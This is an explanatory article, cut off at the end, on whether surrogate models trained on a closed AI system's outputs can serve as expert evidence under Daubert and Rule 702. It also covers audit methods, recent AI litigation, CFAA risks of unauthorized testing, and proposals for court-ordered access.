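# Surrogate models of closed AI systems as expert evidence, and the Daubert test applied to third-party AI evaluations

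## What a surrogate model is and what courts require of expert evidence

A surrogate model is trained on the recorded inputs and outputs of another system to imitate it. Such models matter to lawyers because many AI systems that make decisions about people are closed to outsiders, so an expert witness may have nothing to study except a system's outputs. In a US federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear the expert's testimony, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and a line of Supreme Court cases that begins with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. No reported decision appears to rule directly on a surrogate built by querying a closed system, so for now we can only reason by analogy about how the law treats one.

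Suppose an employer uses an automated hiring screener, bought from a vendor, that reads each application and returns either "advance" or "reject". A rejected applicant suspects that the screener treats two groups of applicants, A and B, differently, but the vendor won't show anyone how it works. The applicant can still submit applications, including pairs that differ only in the details that point to group A or group B, and record the results.

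The screener is a closed system, which means outsiders cannot inspect its code, weights or training data. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the layout of the computation), determine what a model computes. Anyone who had them could run the screener in private and examine its inner workings. The applicant has only query access, also called black-box access, which means they can send inputs and record outputs.

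Suppose the applicant hires an expert, who submits 10,000 applications modelled on real ones to the screener and records its answers. The expert then trains a second model, the surrogate, on 9,000 of those applications and their answers. The expert can test the surrogate in ways the vendor will never allow with the screener, such as running it on a million more applications or tracing which details change its answer.

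This helps the court only if the surrogate behaves like the screener. Fidelity is how closely their outputs match. The expert measures it on the remaining 1,000 applications, called held-out queries because they were not used in training. If the surrogate and the screener give the same answer on 950 of them, the disagreement rate is 5%.

Fidelity measures how often the surrogate matches the screener, not how often it is correct. Suppose the 1,000 held-out applications came from real people, somebody knew which of them would do the job well, and the screener judged 600 of them correctly. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the screener on 50 applicants. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two models is correct about each of those 50, and the surrogate judges between 550 and 650 applicants correctly overall. For the applicant's purposes, the expert should want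 a surrogate that repeats the screener's mistakes, because one that fixed them would be less useful as evidence of what the screener does, even though it would be better at hiring.

### From Frye to Daubert

Ordinary witnesses mostly testify to what they saw or heard, but experts may give opinions, even about things they never observed. Jurors often lack the knowledge to tell a sound method from a bad one, so the judge screens expert testimony first, which lawyers call gatekeeping.

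For about seventy years the dominant test was general acceptance. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not won general acceptance among scientists. Under that test a judge could more or less count how many experts in the relevant field accepted a technique, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges produced with the Federal Judicial Center. The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975 without mentioning *Frye*, and lawyers argued for nearly two decades over whether the old test had survived. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) notes that some states still use it.

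For federal courts, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) ended the argument. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their case on causation relied on animal studies, analysis of the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological studies. The trial judge excluded it because scientists did not generally accept those methods as ways of establishing cause. The justices unanimously rejected general acceptance as the sole test. What they put in its place asks more of the judge, who must now decide whether the testimony is relevant and reliable instead of leaving that to the profession. They offered five factors to help:

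1. Whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or already has. The Court considered this ordinarily a key question.
2. Whether the technique has gone through peer review and publication. Other scientists may catch its flaws, though sound new work is sometimes unpublished.
3. The known or potential rate of error.
4. Whether standards control how people carry out the technique, and whether anyone maintains them.
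5. General acceptance, which is Frye's test reduced to one consideration among several.

Judges may use other factors too, and no single one settles the matter.

Courts call the relevance half of the test "fit." The testimony must bear on the question the court has to decide, so even a flawless study of something else fails. Suppose the screener rejected the applicant in March and the vendor replaced the screener in June. A surrogate trained on July's answers could copy the new version very well and still not fit the case, unless the expert can show that the two versions behave alike.

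Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented from the gatekeeping part of Daubert, objecting that it gave judges "either the obligation or the authority to become amateur scientists". That is a fair worry when a judge has to follow an argument about how one model resembles another. Daubert's looser-sounding test also did not help the Bendectin plaintiffs. On remand, the Ninth Circuit excluded their experts again, partly because the experts had done their research solely for the litigation and had neither published it nor properly explained their method. Research done for a lawsuit can still be admitted, but the side offering it needs other objective support for the method. A surrogate built for one applicant's case would need the same support.

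### Kumho Tire and the particular conclusion

*Daubert* was about scientific testimony, and lower courts were unsure whether it applied to engineers and other experts who were not scientists. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony. A judge may apply whichever *Daubert* factors are reasonable measures of reliability for the expert in question, and has wide latitude in choosing them. The judge therefore has to check a surrogate model's reliability whether building it counts as science, engineering or craft.

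The facts of the case show how narrow the judge's question is. A tire on a minivan blew out and a passenger died. The plaintiffs' expert, Dennis Carlson, wanted to testify that a defect in the tire caused the blowout. He reasoned that tread usually separates from the body of a tire because of a defect or because the tire was run underinflated or overloaded. Running a tire that way should leave physical signs, and Carlson looked for four of them. If he did not find at least two, and nothing suggested a rarer cause, he attributed the separation to a defect.

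This tire was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. It also showed all four signs to a limited degree, and Carlson dismissed each as insignificant. Yet he could not tell from the tread whether the tire had gone more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

The justices upheld the exclusion of Carlson's testimony. They accepted that qualified people can often identify tire abuse by sight and touch, but the trial judge had to decide whether Carlson's method of interpreting small differences could establish why *this* tire failed. The justices found no sign that other experts used the two-out-of-four test and no articles that validated it.

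If the applicant's expert showed that surrogates often imitate closed systems well, they would be roughly where Carlson was with visual inspection in general. The expert would still have to show that this surrogate, trained on these 10,000 answers, can support a conclusion about how this screener treats groups A and B.

### Rule 702 since December 2023

The rulemakers wrote much of this into Rule 702 in 2000 and amended the rule again with effect from December 1, 2023. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give expert testimony if the proponent (the side offering it) "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not" that four conditions hold:

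- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge "will help the trier of fact", meaning the jury or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony "is based on sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it "is the product of reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case at hand.

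The 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" wording to the text of Rule 702. Judges were already supposed to apply that standard, but they had to find it in a footnote to *Daubert* or a brief passage in a long committee note. Capra (2024), who was the drafting committee's reporter throughout, describes how the change came about in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Many courts had been treating conditions (b) and (d) as matters for the jury, and the committee, after some hesitation, decided to write the standard of proof into the rule itself.

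The other change was to condition (d), which used to require that "the expert has reliably applied" the method. It now concerns the opinion itself. Capra had drafted a blunter fifth condition that barred experts from overstating their conclusions. The Justice Department opposed it, and committee members expected constant disputes over single words, such as whether an accident expert may say that a driver "definitely" caused a crash. The committee reworded (d) as a compromise. In its note on the amendment, it told judges not to nitpick or demand perfection, but also not to let experts make claims that their data and method can't support.

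That limit could matter a good deal to the applicant's expert. Suppose all 10,000 applications were for warehouse jobs, and the surrogate advances group A noticeably more often than group B. If the surrogate is good enough, the expert can give an opinion about how the screener handles warehouse applications like those tested. But the queries could not show that the screener disfavours group B for every job the employer fills, or that the vendor meant it to, so under (d) the judge should exclude either opinion even if the rest of the testimony is admitted.

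### Admissibility and weight

The judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence at all. The jury, where there is one, then decides the evidence's weight, which is how much it counts.

The proponent has to show that the expert's opinion is more likely than not reliable, but does not have to show that it is correct. In its notes to the rule, the committee adopts an appeals court's statement that the reliability requirement "is lower than the merits standard of correctness". A judge may therefore have to let an expert testify even if the judge thinks the expert is probably wrong. Experts on opposite sides can both testify, using competing methods from the same field.

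In the screener case, the judge might find it more likely than not that 10,000 queries are enough, that the expert trained and tested the surrogate soundly, and that the opinion stays within the results, and so let the expert testify. On cross-examination, the vendor's lawyer could emphasize the 50 mismatches and how few of the test applications listed foreign degrees. The vendor could then call its own expert, who built a different surrogate by another respectable method and found no gap between the groups. If the jury gave the applicant's expert little credit and found for the vendor, that verdict would not mean the judge was wrong to admit the testimony.

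Courts have often treated questions of admissibility, which are for the judge, as questions of weight, which are for the jury. The Daubert opinion includes a remark that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible" evidence. Some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky testimony and let the jury evaluate it. The National Academies manual calls that reading a mistake, since the remark covers only evidence that has already passed the judge's test. The 2023 committee took the same view. Its example of a question of weight is an expert who has a sufficient basis but has not read every study. The judge decides whether the basis is sufficient, but need not make a finding if nobody objects.

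How strictly judges should screen expert testimony is still in dispute. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived lawsuits alleging that using Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It held that the trial judge had wrongly excluded the plaintiffs' experts, but cautioned that its decision was neither political nor scientific, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*. The law professor David Bernstein objected in Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026). He wrote that the court described gatekeeping as a shield against "junk science", whereas Rule 702 requires reliability, and plenty of unreliable testimony is not junk science. He also thought that the appeals judges had in practice decided the question afresh, although *General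 Electric v. Joiner* (1997) allows them to reverse such rulings only for abuse of discretion.

Bernstein is not neutral, having called for amending Rule 702 in a 2015 article with Eric Lasker that Capra brought to the committee's attention. But the text of the rule does seem to support Bernstein on the "junk science" point. Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, and several retailers have asked the Second Circuit to revisit the decision, according to Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits*. While courts differ like this, one court could plausibly let a jury hear evidence from a surrogate that another court would exclude.

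### Evidence from an AI system and evidence about one

*Machine Learning Evidence* (Nutter, 2019) separates two problems that discussions of "AI evidence" tend to conflate. In some cases, the dispute is about an AI system's conduct, such as whether an employer is liable when an algorithm that pre-screens résumés marks down women or minorities. In others, the system's output is offered as proof, such as when lip-reading software is used to show jurors what a person said in a silent video. Most legal writing on Rule 702 and AI addresses output offered as proof, as does the proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence.

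A surrogate is a machine-learning model whose output the expert offers as proof of how another AI system behaves. The judge therefore has to be satisfied both that the surrogate is sound machine learning and that its behaviour is evidence of how the screener behaves.

Singh and Devi point out that courts often don't know what proprietary data a vendor used to test its system, and that trade secrecy can limit peer review. They conclude that many AI tools could fail Daubert without thorough independent validation. The applicant's expert can answer much of this standard criticism for the surrogate, because the expert made it and can hand over its training data, code, weights and the record of queries. Only the screener remains secret, and its vendor can run both models on any applications it chooses to look for further mismatches once it has the surrogate.

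Nutter is more optimistic, arguing that machine-learning evidence would "surely" meet Rule 702 and Daubert, and that the main difficulty is how much weight to give it, since often nobody can explain how a model reached its answer. Nutter was writing four years before the 2023 amendment, about tools such as face and voice recognition software in criminal trials. Surrogates raise a different explanation problem. The expert may choose a model simple enough to explain line by line to a jury, but that explains only the surrogate, and the screener could be reaching the same answers in another way.

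## Choosing between recorded outputs and a surrogate

The applicant's expert already has 10,000 recorded answers from the screener, and those are enough to support some claims. Training a surrogate adds a step that the vendor can attack, so the expert should first work out whether the claim needs one.

In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) sort audits of closed systems into two forms, named after two kinds of police work. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor checks recorded outputs against an exact rule, as a constable checks parked cars. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor trains a surrogate and examines it for an explanation of the system's behavior, as a detective works out how a murder happened from a few facts.

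### Checking a declared price ranking

A rule check needs a system to query and a rule that is either true or false of its inputs and outputs. The auditor then goes through four steps:

1. Pick one or more inputs.
2. Send them to the system and record the outputs.
3. Check whether the rule holds for them.
4. If it doesn't, stop and report the breach. If it does, go back to step 1, until the inputs or the budget of queries runs out.

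Le Merrer and colleagues use a flight search site as their example. A user enters two airports and some dates and gets back an ordered list of flights, f₁, f₂ and so on. Suppose the company behind the site declares that it ranks flights by price, cheapest first. The rule for any two flights in a list is then:

if i ≤ j, then cost(fᵢ) ≤ cost(fⱼ)

The declaration means that no flight may appear above a cheaper one. If a search puts a $310 flight third and a $280 flight fifth, the declaration is false for that search. Anyone who can read the saved results page can check this without statistics, a second model or a theory of how the site works.

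Showing that the company keeps its promise is much harder. Proving it would require trying every possible search, and most systems accept far too many inputs for that. The budget usually runs out first, and the auditor can only say that breaches are probably rare. Le Merrer and colleagues put the chance of a breach at less than 1/N after N queries that find none. That is a little too low, since the usual 95% upper limit for random, independent queries is about 3/N. After 10,000 searches with no breach, the site could still be breaking its promise in about 3 of every 10,000 searches, or more often in kinds of search that the auditor never sampled.

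The rule must also be exact. An auditor can check a promise to show no ads to anyone who gives an age below nine, but cannot check a promise to show them no shocking videos until somebody defines "shocking". The inputs can also cause legal problems. Airport names and dates are public, but real résumés taken from the web contain personal data, and a judge might exclude the results of an audit that fed them to a recruitment system for that reason.

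A rule can cover groups as well as single outputs. Le Merrer and colleagues discuss Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known test of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems did 8.1% to 20.6% worse on female faces than on male ones. A rule based on this test could require, for example, that accuracy for each group be more than 60% of accuracy for everyone else. An expert can therefore prove a statistical difference from recorded outputs alone, if the test set suits the claim.

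### Looking for a hidden preference

Now suppose the company says only that it ranks flights by "relevance", and a rival airline suspects that it favours a partner. Because the company has stated no specific rule, no single pair of results can show a violation. The partner's more expensive flight might appear above the rival's cheaper one because it is shorter, has fewer stops or leaves at a better time. The auditor has to estimate where the partner's flights would have ranked if only the airline had been different, including in searches that nobody ran.

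For this, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a different procedure:

1. Write a new input, designed to draw out something informative.
2. Send it to the system and record the output.
3. Retrain the surrogate on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat until the query budget is gone.
5. Analyse the surrogate for the suspected behaviour.

In the flight example, the auditor would collect many rankings and see how well price, duration, layovers, departure time and airline explain them. If the airline still matters after the auditor has accounted for the other factors, favouritism becomes a plausible explanation. American Airlines once showed such favouritism in its reservation system, SABRE, by putting competitors' flights on the second page of results.

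But the auditor might have left out a relevant factor. If the partner's flights are more punctual and the site rewards punctuality, a surrogate trained without punctuality data could attribute that advantage to the airline's name. Even a surrogate that copied the rankings perfectly would not show that the company intended to favour its partner, which is what the rival would most like to prove.

Le Merrer and colleagues' steps for this kind of audit include confirming the surrogate's results on the real system, which can change what the court has to decide. Suppose analysis of the screener's surrogate suggests that applicants are at a disadvantage if they live in certain ZIP codes where most of group B live. The expert can write 200 pairs of applications that differ only in ZIP code, send them to the screener itself and offer its answers as the evidence. The surrogate's fidelity then matters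 much less, because the expert used it only to decide what to test. This won't work if the vendor has blocked the expert or replaced the screener, in which case the surrogate may be the best evidence left.

Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that rule checks are better suited to prosecution. Someone could find the same outputs by hand, so a court should give those outputs the same value as manually collected evidence. They expect surrogate audits to serve mostly for whistleblowing, because a court that admitted one would probably give it little weight. They write, "Every statement made on the surrogate is an assumption." That goes a bit far, since testing on held-out queries measures how often the surrogate is right about the system, though not whether it is right about a particular untested case.

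Their conclusion is a prediction, made mainly with French law in mind. They wrote in 2022 that courts had not yet addressed the question, and that surrogate evidence could prove as strong as DNA in a paternity test or as secondary as DNA often is in a criminal trial. No reported ruling since appears to have settled it.

### Recorded outputs in court

Courts have dealt with recorded outputs several times. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine songwriters. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a claim over the misattribution of altered lyrics. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics almost word for word. Some outputs contained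 invented passages, but the judges still found the songs recognisable, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

The judges drew a conclusion about the inside of the system from those outputs. They accepted that prompting can show whether a model contains a protected work, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. The inference is short because a model is very unlikely to produce a whole verse of a known song by chance. If the prompt didn't supply the words and the model couldn't look them up, it must have stored them in some form. A surrogate wouldn't help prove such a claim, because it could have learned the lyrics from the outputs used to train it. The judgment isn't final; Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

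The *New York Times* attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles to its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that the publishers' many examples, together with widely publicised instances, made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. OpenAI later asked the court to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs behind one exhibit, and to let it question the consultant who worked on that exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The prompts matter because an output that copies an article proves much less if the prompt contained most of the article.

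By September 2026 the argument had moved from whether ChatGPT reproduces articles to how often. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, which means a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* sets out the figures in OpenAI's brief:

- OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012%. The experts for the *Times* and the Daily News papers put the rate at 0.00011%.
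- Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works produced more than 68,000 outputs and no reproductions.
- More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works recovered 2.3% of each work on average.
- The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on non-public models, and got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case.

The two sides' experts nearly agree about the logs but disagree about which number matters. Twenty-four in 20 million may well be the right figure for how often ordinary users receive copied text, but it is little evidence of how much text the models have stored. Of the roughly 10.8 million works the publishers are suing over, 2.6% would be about 280,000. The 68,000 clean outputs are also weaker evidence than they look, because even if treated as independent, they could not rule out a copying rate of about 1 in 23,000 for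 prompts of that kind.

The publishers also dispute the sample, alleging in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) that OpenAI skewed it by replacing millions of the logs they had requested. Until the court resolves that motion, they are seeking summary judgment on outputs only against Microsoft. The court had set no date for argument when the parties filed in September, and it appears not to have ruled on the experts' output studies since.

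In *New Mexico v. Meta*, the recorded outputs came from fake Facebook and Instagram accounts on which investigators for the state's attorney general posed as children aged 14 and younger. The platforms served these accounts sexually explicit material even when the investigators had shown no interest in it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. Meta objected that the state had "cherry-picked" its evidence and asked the court to exclude the undercover investigation's findings. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused, according to *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case* in Daily Citizen, which is published by an advocacy group.

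At trial, Meta's lawyers challenged how a witness had obtained outputs. They asked the former engineering director why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos while testing Instagram's safety features (Hughes, 2026, *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial*). This is a reasonable challenge to any test of a system that adapts to its user, because the tester's behaviour is part of the input.

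The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Jurors could not have counted violations from any collection of fake accounts, since the count depended on how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because nobody properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if somebody had.

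Biedscheid then held a second phase without a jury and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm. In the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he relied on Meta's records for how often Instagram connected adults with children. A 2019 internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Investigators with fake accounts can show that such contact happens, but they could hardly have measured that percentage. Demonstrations of the website and app during the trial were enough for a simpler question, whether users can easily find Meta's reports on harmful content.

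Biedscheid also accepted long chains of inference from experts. Zachary Ward, a witness for the state, used survey data and medical literature to estimate that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but Biedscheid found Ward's more thorough. A state judge's view of a statistical study doesn't show how a federal judge would treat a surrogate under Rule 702. But it suggests that Le Merrer and colleagues may be too pessimistic, since an opinion about cases nobody observed directly can still persuade a court.

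### Matching the evidence to the claim

Suppose 4,000 of the expert's 10,000 applications form 2,000 pairs, identical except for the details that point to group A or group B. The screener gives both applications the same result in 1,880 pairs. It advances only the group A version in 100 pairs and only the group B version in 20. If the group details made no difference, those 120 pairs should divide about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven would be far below one in a billion. The expert can therefore prove by counting that the screener advances the group A versions more often, by 4 percentage points (80 out of 2,000).

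A surrogate would make the same claim harder to prove. If it disagrees with the screener on 5% of queries in each group, its rate for either group could be off by as much as 5 points. A 4-point gap in the surrogate's answers might then come entirely from its mistakes.

The rejected applicant also wants to know why the screener rejected *them*. The expert can submit the original application and a copy with only the group details changed, each several times in case the answers vary. If the screener consistently rejects the original and advances the altered copy, those details made the difference. But if the vendor has replaced the version that rejected the applicant, the expert can no longer run this test. The expert could instead test a surrogate trained on the old version's answers, but would then have to infer from the surrogate's answers how the old version would have responded.

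| Claim about the screener | Least inferential evidence that could prove it | What the court must still accept |
|---|---|---|
| It gave one unlawful output | The recorded output, with its input and date | The record is genuine and the output breaks the law |
| It advances groups A and B at different rates | Its actual decisions on real applicants or, without those, its answers to a representative sample of applications | The sample resembles the people who really apply |
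| It uses a forbidden factor | Its repeated answers to paired applications that differ only in that factor | The altered details signal the forbidden factor and nothing else |
| A forbidden factor caused one person's rejection | Its repeated answers to that person's application, with and without the factor changed, from the version that rejected them | The test reproduces the original conditions, and the employer followed the screener's answer |

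## Getting access and recording the queries

A vendor that won't explain its screener probably won't let an outside expert test it, and if it did, it would know which applications were tests. The expert could send invented applications without asking, or the applicant could sue and ask a judge to order access. Either way, the vendor's lawyers will later look for faults in the queries.

### Querying without permission

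The most likely legal problem is breach of contract. A screener's terms of service might forbid false information, automated submissions or training another model on its answers, and 10,000 invented applications could break all three terms. The vendor could close the expert's accounts or sue.

Testers also risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or exceeding authorized access. If breaking a website's terms ended a user's authorization, every fake application could be an offence.

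Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, worried about this when they planned a test much like the expert's. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring sites to see whether race, gender or age changed how the sites ranked candidates. Before starting, they and other researchers sued the government. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the CFAA "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". Because the planned research was therefore not a crime, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

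The 2020 decision is useful but weak authority. In 2018 the same court had read the Act as prohibiting the fictitious accounts. The ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, calls the 2020 decision "just one judge's opinion" on its *Sandvig v. Barr* page. Website owners can also still sue people who break their terms, as the consultancy DisputeSoft points out.

Wilson and Mislove had planned to state in every fake profile that the person wasn't real, so that nobody would waste time on it. The applicant's expert can't do this, because the notice would also be part of the screener's input and might change the result. Withdrawing each application as soon as the result arrives would be a reasonable substitute.

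In June 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he could lawfully use for work. The justices held six to three that this was not a crime under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A person with access to a computer breaks the law by entering parts of it that are off limits, not by having a bad reason for looking. Justice Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*.

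However, a footnote in the ruling leaves open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or contracts and policies too. The footnote puzzled the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who thought the ruling had settled this question (Schneier, 2021, *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*). A public application form seems to count as an open gate. But Schneier also notes that the ruling doesn't protect former employees who go back into systems after losing their access. An expert who returns under new names after the vendor has blocked them is in a worryingly similar position.

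No federal statute appears to give people who test AI systems a general safe harbour. The closest US protection is a Justice Department charging policy from May 2022, which directs prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Under the policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring websites is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department can change the policy, however, and vendors can still sue. Before then, the *Sandvig* judge had found that similar guidance did not remove the threat of prosecution. In the EU, the law requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers some data.

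### Asking a court for access

The safer course is discovery, the pretrial procedure for obtaining evidence from the other side. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, the evidence must be relevant and the request proportional to the needs of the case. To show that, the applicant has to explain what the screener's internals or records would prove, which is hard without having seen them.

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) reviewed lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They repeatedly found what they call a Catch-22, in which a party needs evidence to justify access but needs access to get the evidence. They use "privatization of proof" to mean that a private company controls the proof and can demand a justification its opponent cannot give.

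In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates against job applicants, and they asked for the data Workday had used to check it for bias. Workday said no such data existed, and the court accepted this. Workday withheld its internal audits as legally privileged, and the court asked for more briefing. Workday also withheld records of applicants and their outcomes, which were on its servers, arguing that the records belonged to the employers. But it agreed to produce training data for one model and documents describing the screening tool's inputs and functions.

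Getting access is easier when the vendor is a defendant, as Workday is. If the applicant sued only the employer, the vendor of the screening tool would be a nonparty, and courts protect nonparties more strongly against demands for evidence.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies usually have more of than their opponents:

- **Models.** The vendor can run any version of the screener it has kept, on any input.
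- **Data**, such as the examples used for training and testing.
- **Documentation** of how and why the vendor's staff designed the screener as they did.
- **Logs** of what the screener did with real applicants.
- **Expertise**, which a party needs even to know what to ask for.
- **Compute**, meaning the processing power to run large tests or train a comparable model.
- **Infrastructure**, the software tools for doing that work.

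Arguments about access tend to be about models and data, but Cen and colleagues think three other kinds of access deserve more attention. They also argue that one kind can often replace another. The most secret item isn't always the most useful. When Houston teachers challenged the software that scored them, their expert saw some of its code under a protective order but couldn't reproduce any teacher's score, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers.

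### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test, built from existing discovery principles, that a judge could use to rule on requests for access. No court appears to have adopted it.

1. The judge compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the party making it can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. The judge works out a baseline, which is the least access that would let the requesting party reproduce the elements of its legal claim. The request passes if it offers at least as much benefit for its risk as the baseline does:

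   requested access benefit / requested access risk ≥ baseline access benefit / baseline access risk

3. The company may offer something else instead. The judge accepts the offer only if it works as well for what the requesting party wants to prove and doesn't lower the ratio. A company that cares above all about secrecy could even refuse access and let the jury draw an unfavourable conclusion.

"Benefit" here means roughly what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access. "Risk" is the harm disclosure might do to the company, multiplied by its probability.

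Suppose again that the vendor replaced the screener in June, after the March rejection, and that all of the expert's 10,000 answers came from the new version. The applicant can show that the new version favours group A, but the claim is about the old version, which the vendor can still run. The request therefore passes the first step.

For a hiring case, Cen and colleagues suggest a baseline of query access, information on how the employer uses the system and possibly a sample of applications. With invented figures, the second step might look like this:

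| Access requested | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: queries to the March version, its settings and a sample of applications | $400,000 | 2% chance of losing $2 million = $40,000 | 10 |
| Baseline plus the March version's decisions on real applicants, without names | $600,000 | 2.5% chance of losing $2 million = $50,000 | 12 |
| The March version's weights | $3 million | 10% chance of losing $20 million = $2 million | 1.5 |

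The applicant would automatically get the baseline, since any ratio equals itself, and would also get the decisions. The request for the weights would fail. The vendor might then offer to run the expert's applications and send back the answers. That could be enough if the expert could verify, perhaps by having a neutral specialist watch, that the vendor used the March version and did not change the inputs. A summary of the vendor's own bias tests would not be enough.

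The inequality is less exact than it looks. If a strict protective order cut the chance of a leaked set of weights from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to $200,000 and the ratio would rise to 15, the highest in the table. Nobody can measure that probability well enough to tell which figure is right. The definition of benefit is also odd, because it treats weights as valuable when they are expensive to copy, even if they wouldn't help the applicant prove anything. Cen and colleagues chose it because nobody can know in advance how likely the access is to prove the claim, and they rely on the third step to correct overestimates. The test seems most useful for making both sides state their needs and fears.

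### What a rough surrogate is good for

A surrogate too inaccurate for trial might still help the applicant get access to the screener. Suppose the vendor blocks the expert after 600 applications. The expert trains a surrogate on 500 of them, and it disagrees with the screener on 15 of the remaining 100. A 15% disagreement rate is too high to prove a 4-point gap between the groups, and a judge could well exclude the surrogate under Rule 702.

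A judge decides a discovery request on relevance and proportionality, not on whether an expert's opinion is fit for a jury. If the surrogate's answers depend heavily on gaps in employment, and members of group B have more of those gaps, the applicant can make a narrow request for the March version's answers to 200 pairs of applications that differ only in an employment gap. The request would put little burden on the vendor, and it would be hard to call it a speculative search for evidence.

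No court seems to have ruled on a surrogate offered to support a request for access, though in one DNA case that Cen and colleagues describe, a fault in a rival program's code helped the defence get access to the program at issue. The applicant should also avoid overstating what the surrogate shows, because if it already proved the claim, the vendor could answer that the applicant didn't need more access.

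### Choosing and repeating the queries

Once the expert has access, the sample of applications has to resemble the population the claim is about. Suppose 90% of the employer's applicants want warehouse jobs and 10% want driving jobs, and the screener favours group A by 2 percentage points for warehouse jobs and 10 points for driving jobs. The overall gap is 2.8 points. An expert who submitted equal numbers of warehouse and driving applications and averaged the results would report a gap of 6 points. The expert can correct for this by weighting the results, but only if they know the real proportions, which is a good reason to ask for a sample of applications in discovery.

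Some systems give different answers to the same input. If the screener uses a language model that picks its words partly at random, it might advance a given application 70% of the time. Two identical copies of it would get different results 42% of the time, so a single mismatched pair is almost no evidence of discrimination.

The number of times to repeat a query depends on the claim. To show why the screener rejected this applicant, the expert might submit the original application 20 times and a copy with altered group details another 20 times. If the screener advanced the original 6 times and the copy 14 times, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about once in 40 tries. If the expert instead wants to estimate a gap between whole groups with a limited number of queries, it's better to send a larger number of distinct applications than to repeat the same ones,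 though a few repeats are still needed to find out whether the answers vary at all.

The expert should hold everything else constant, including the job advertised, the file format and any settings that the interface exposes. Fresh accounts help if the screener might retain information from earlier applications. Sending the two versions of each pair in random order and close together in time is also wise. If the expert sent all the group A versions in May and all the group B versions in June, the effect of an update between the two would look like discrimination.

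For every query, the log should contain at least:

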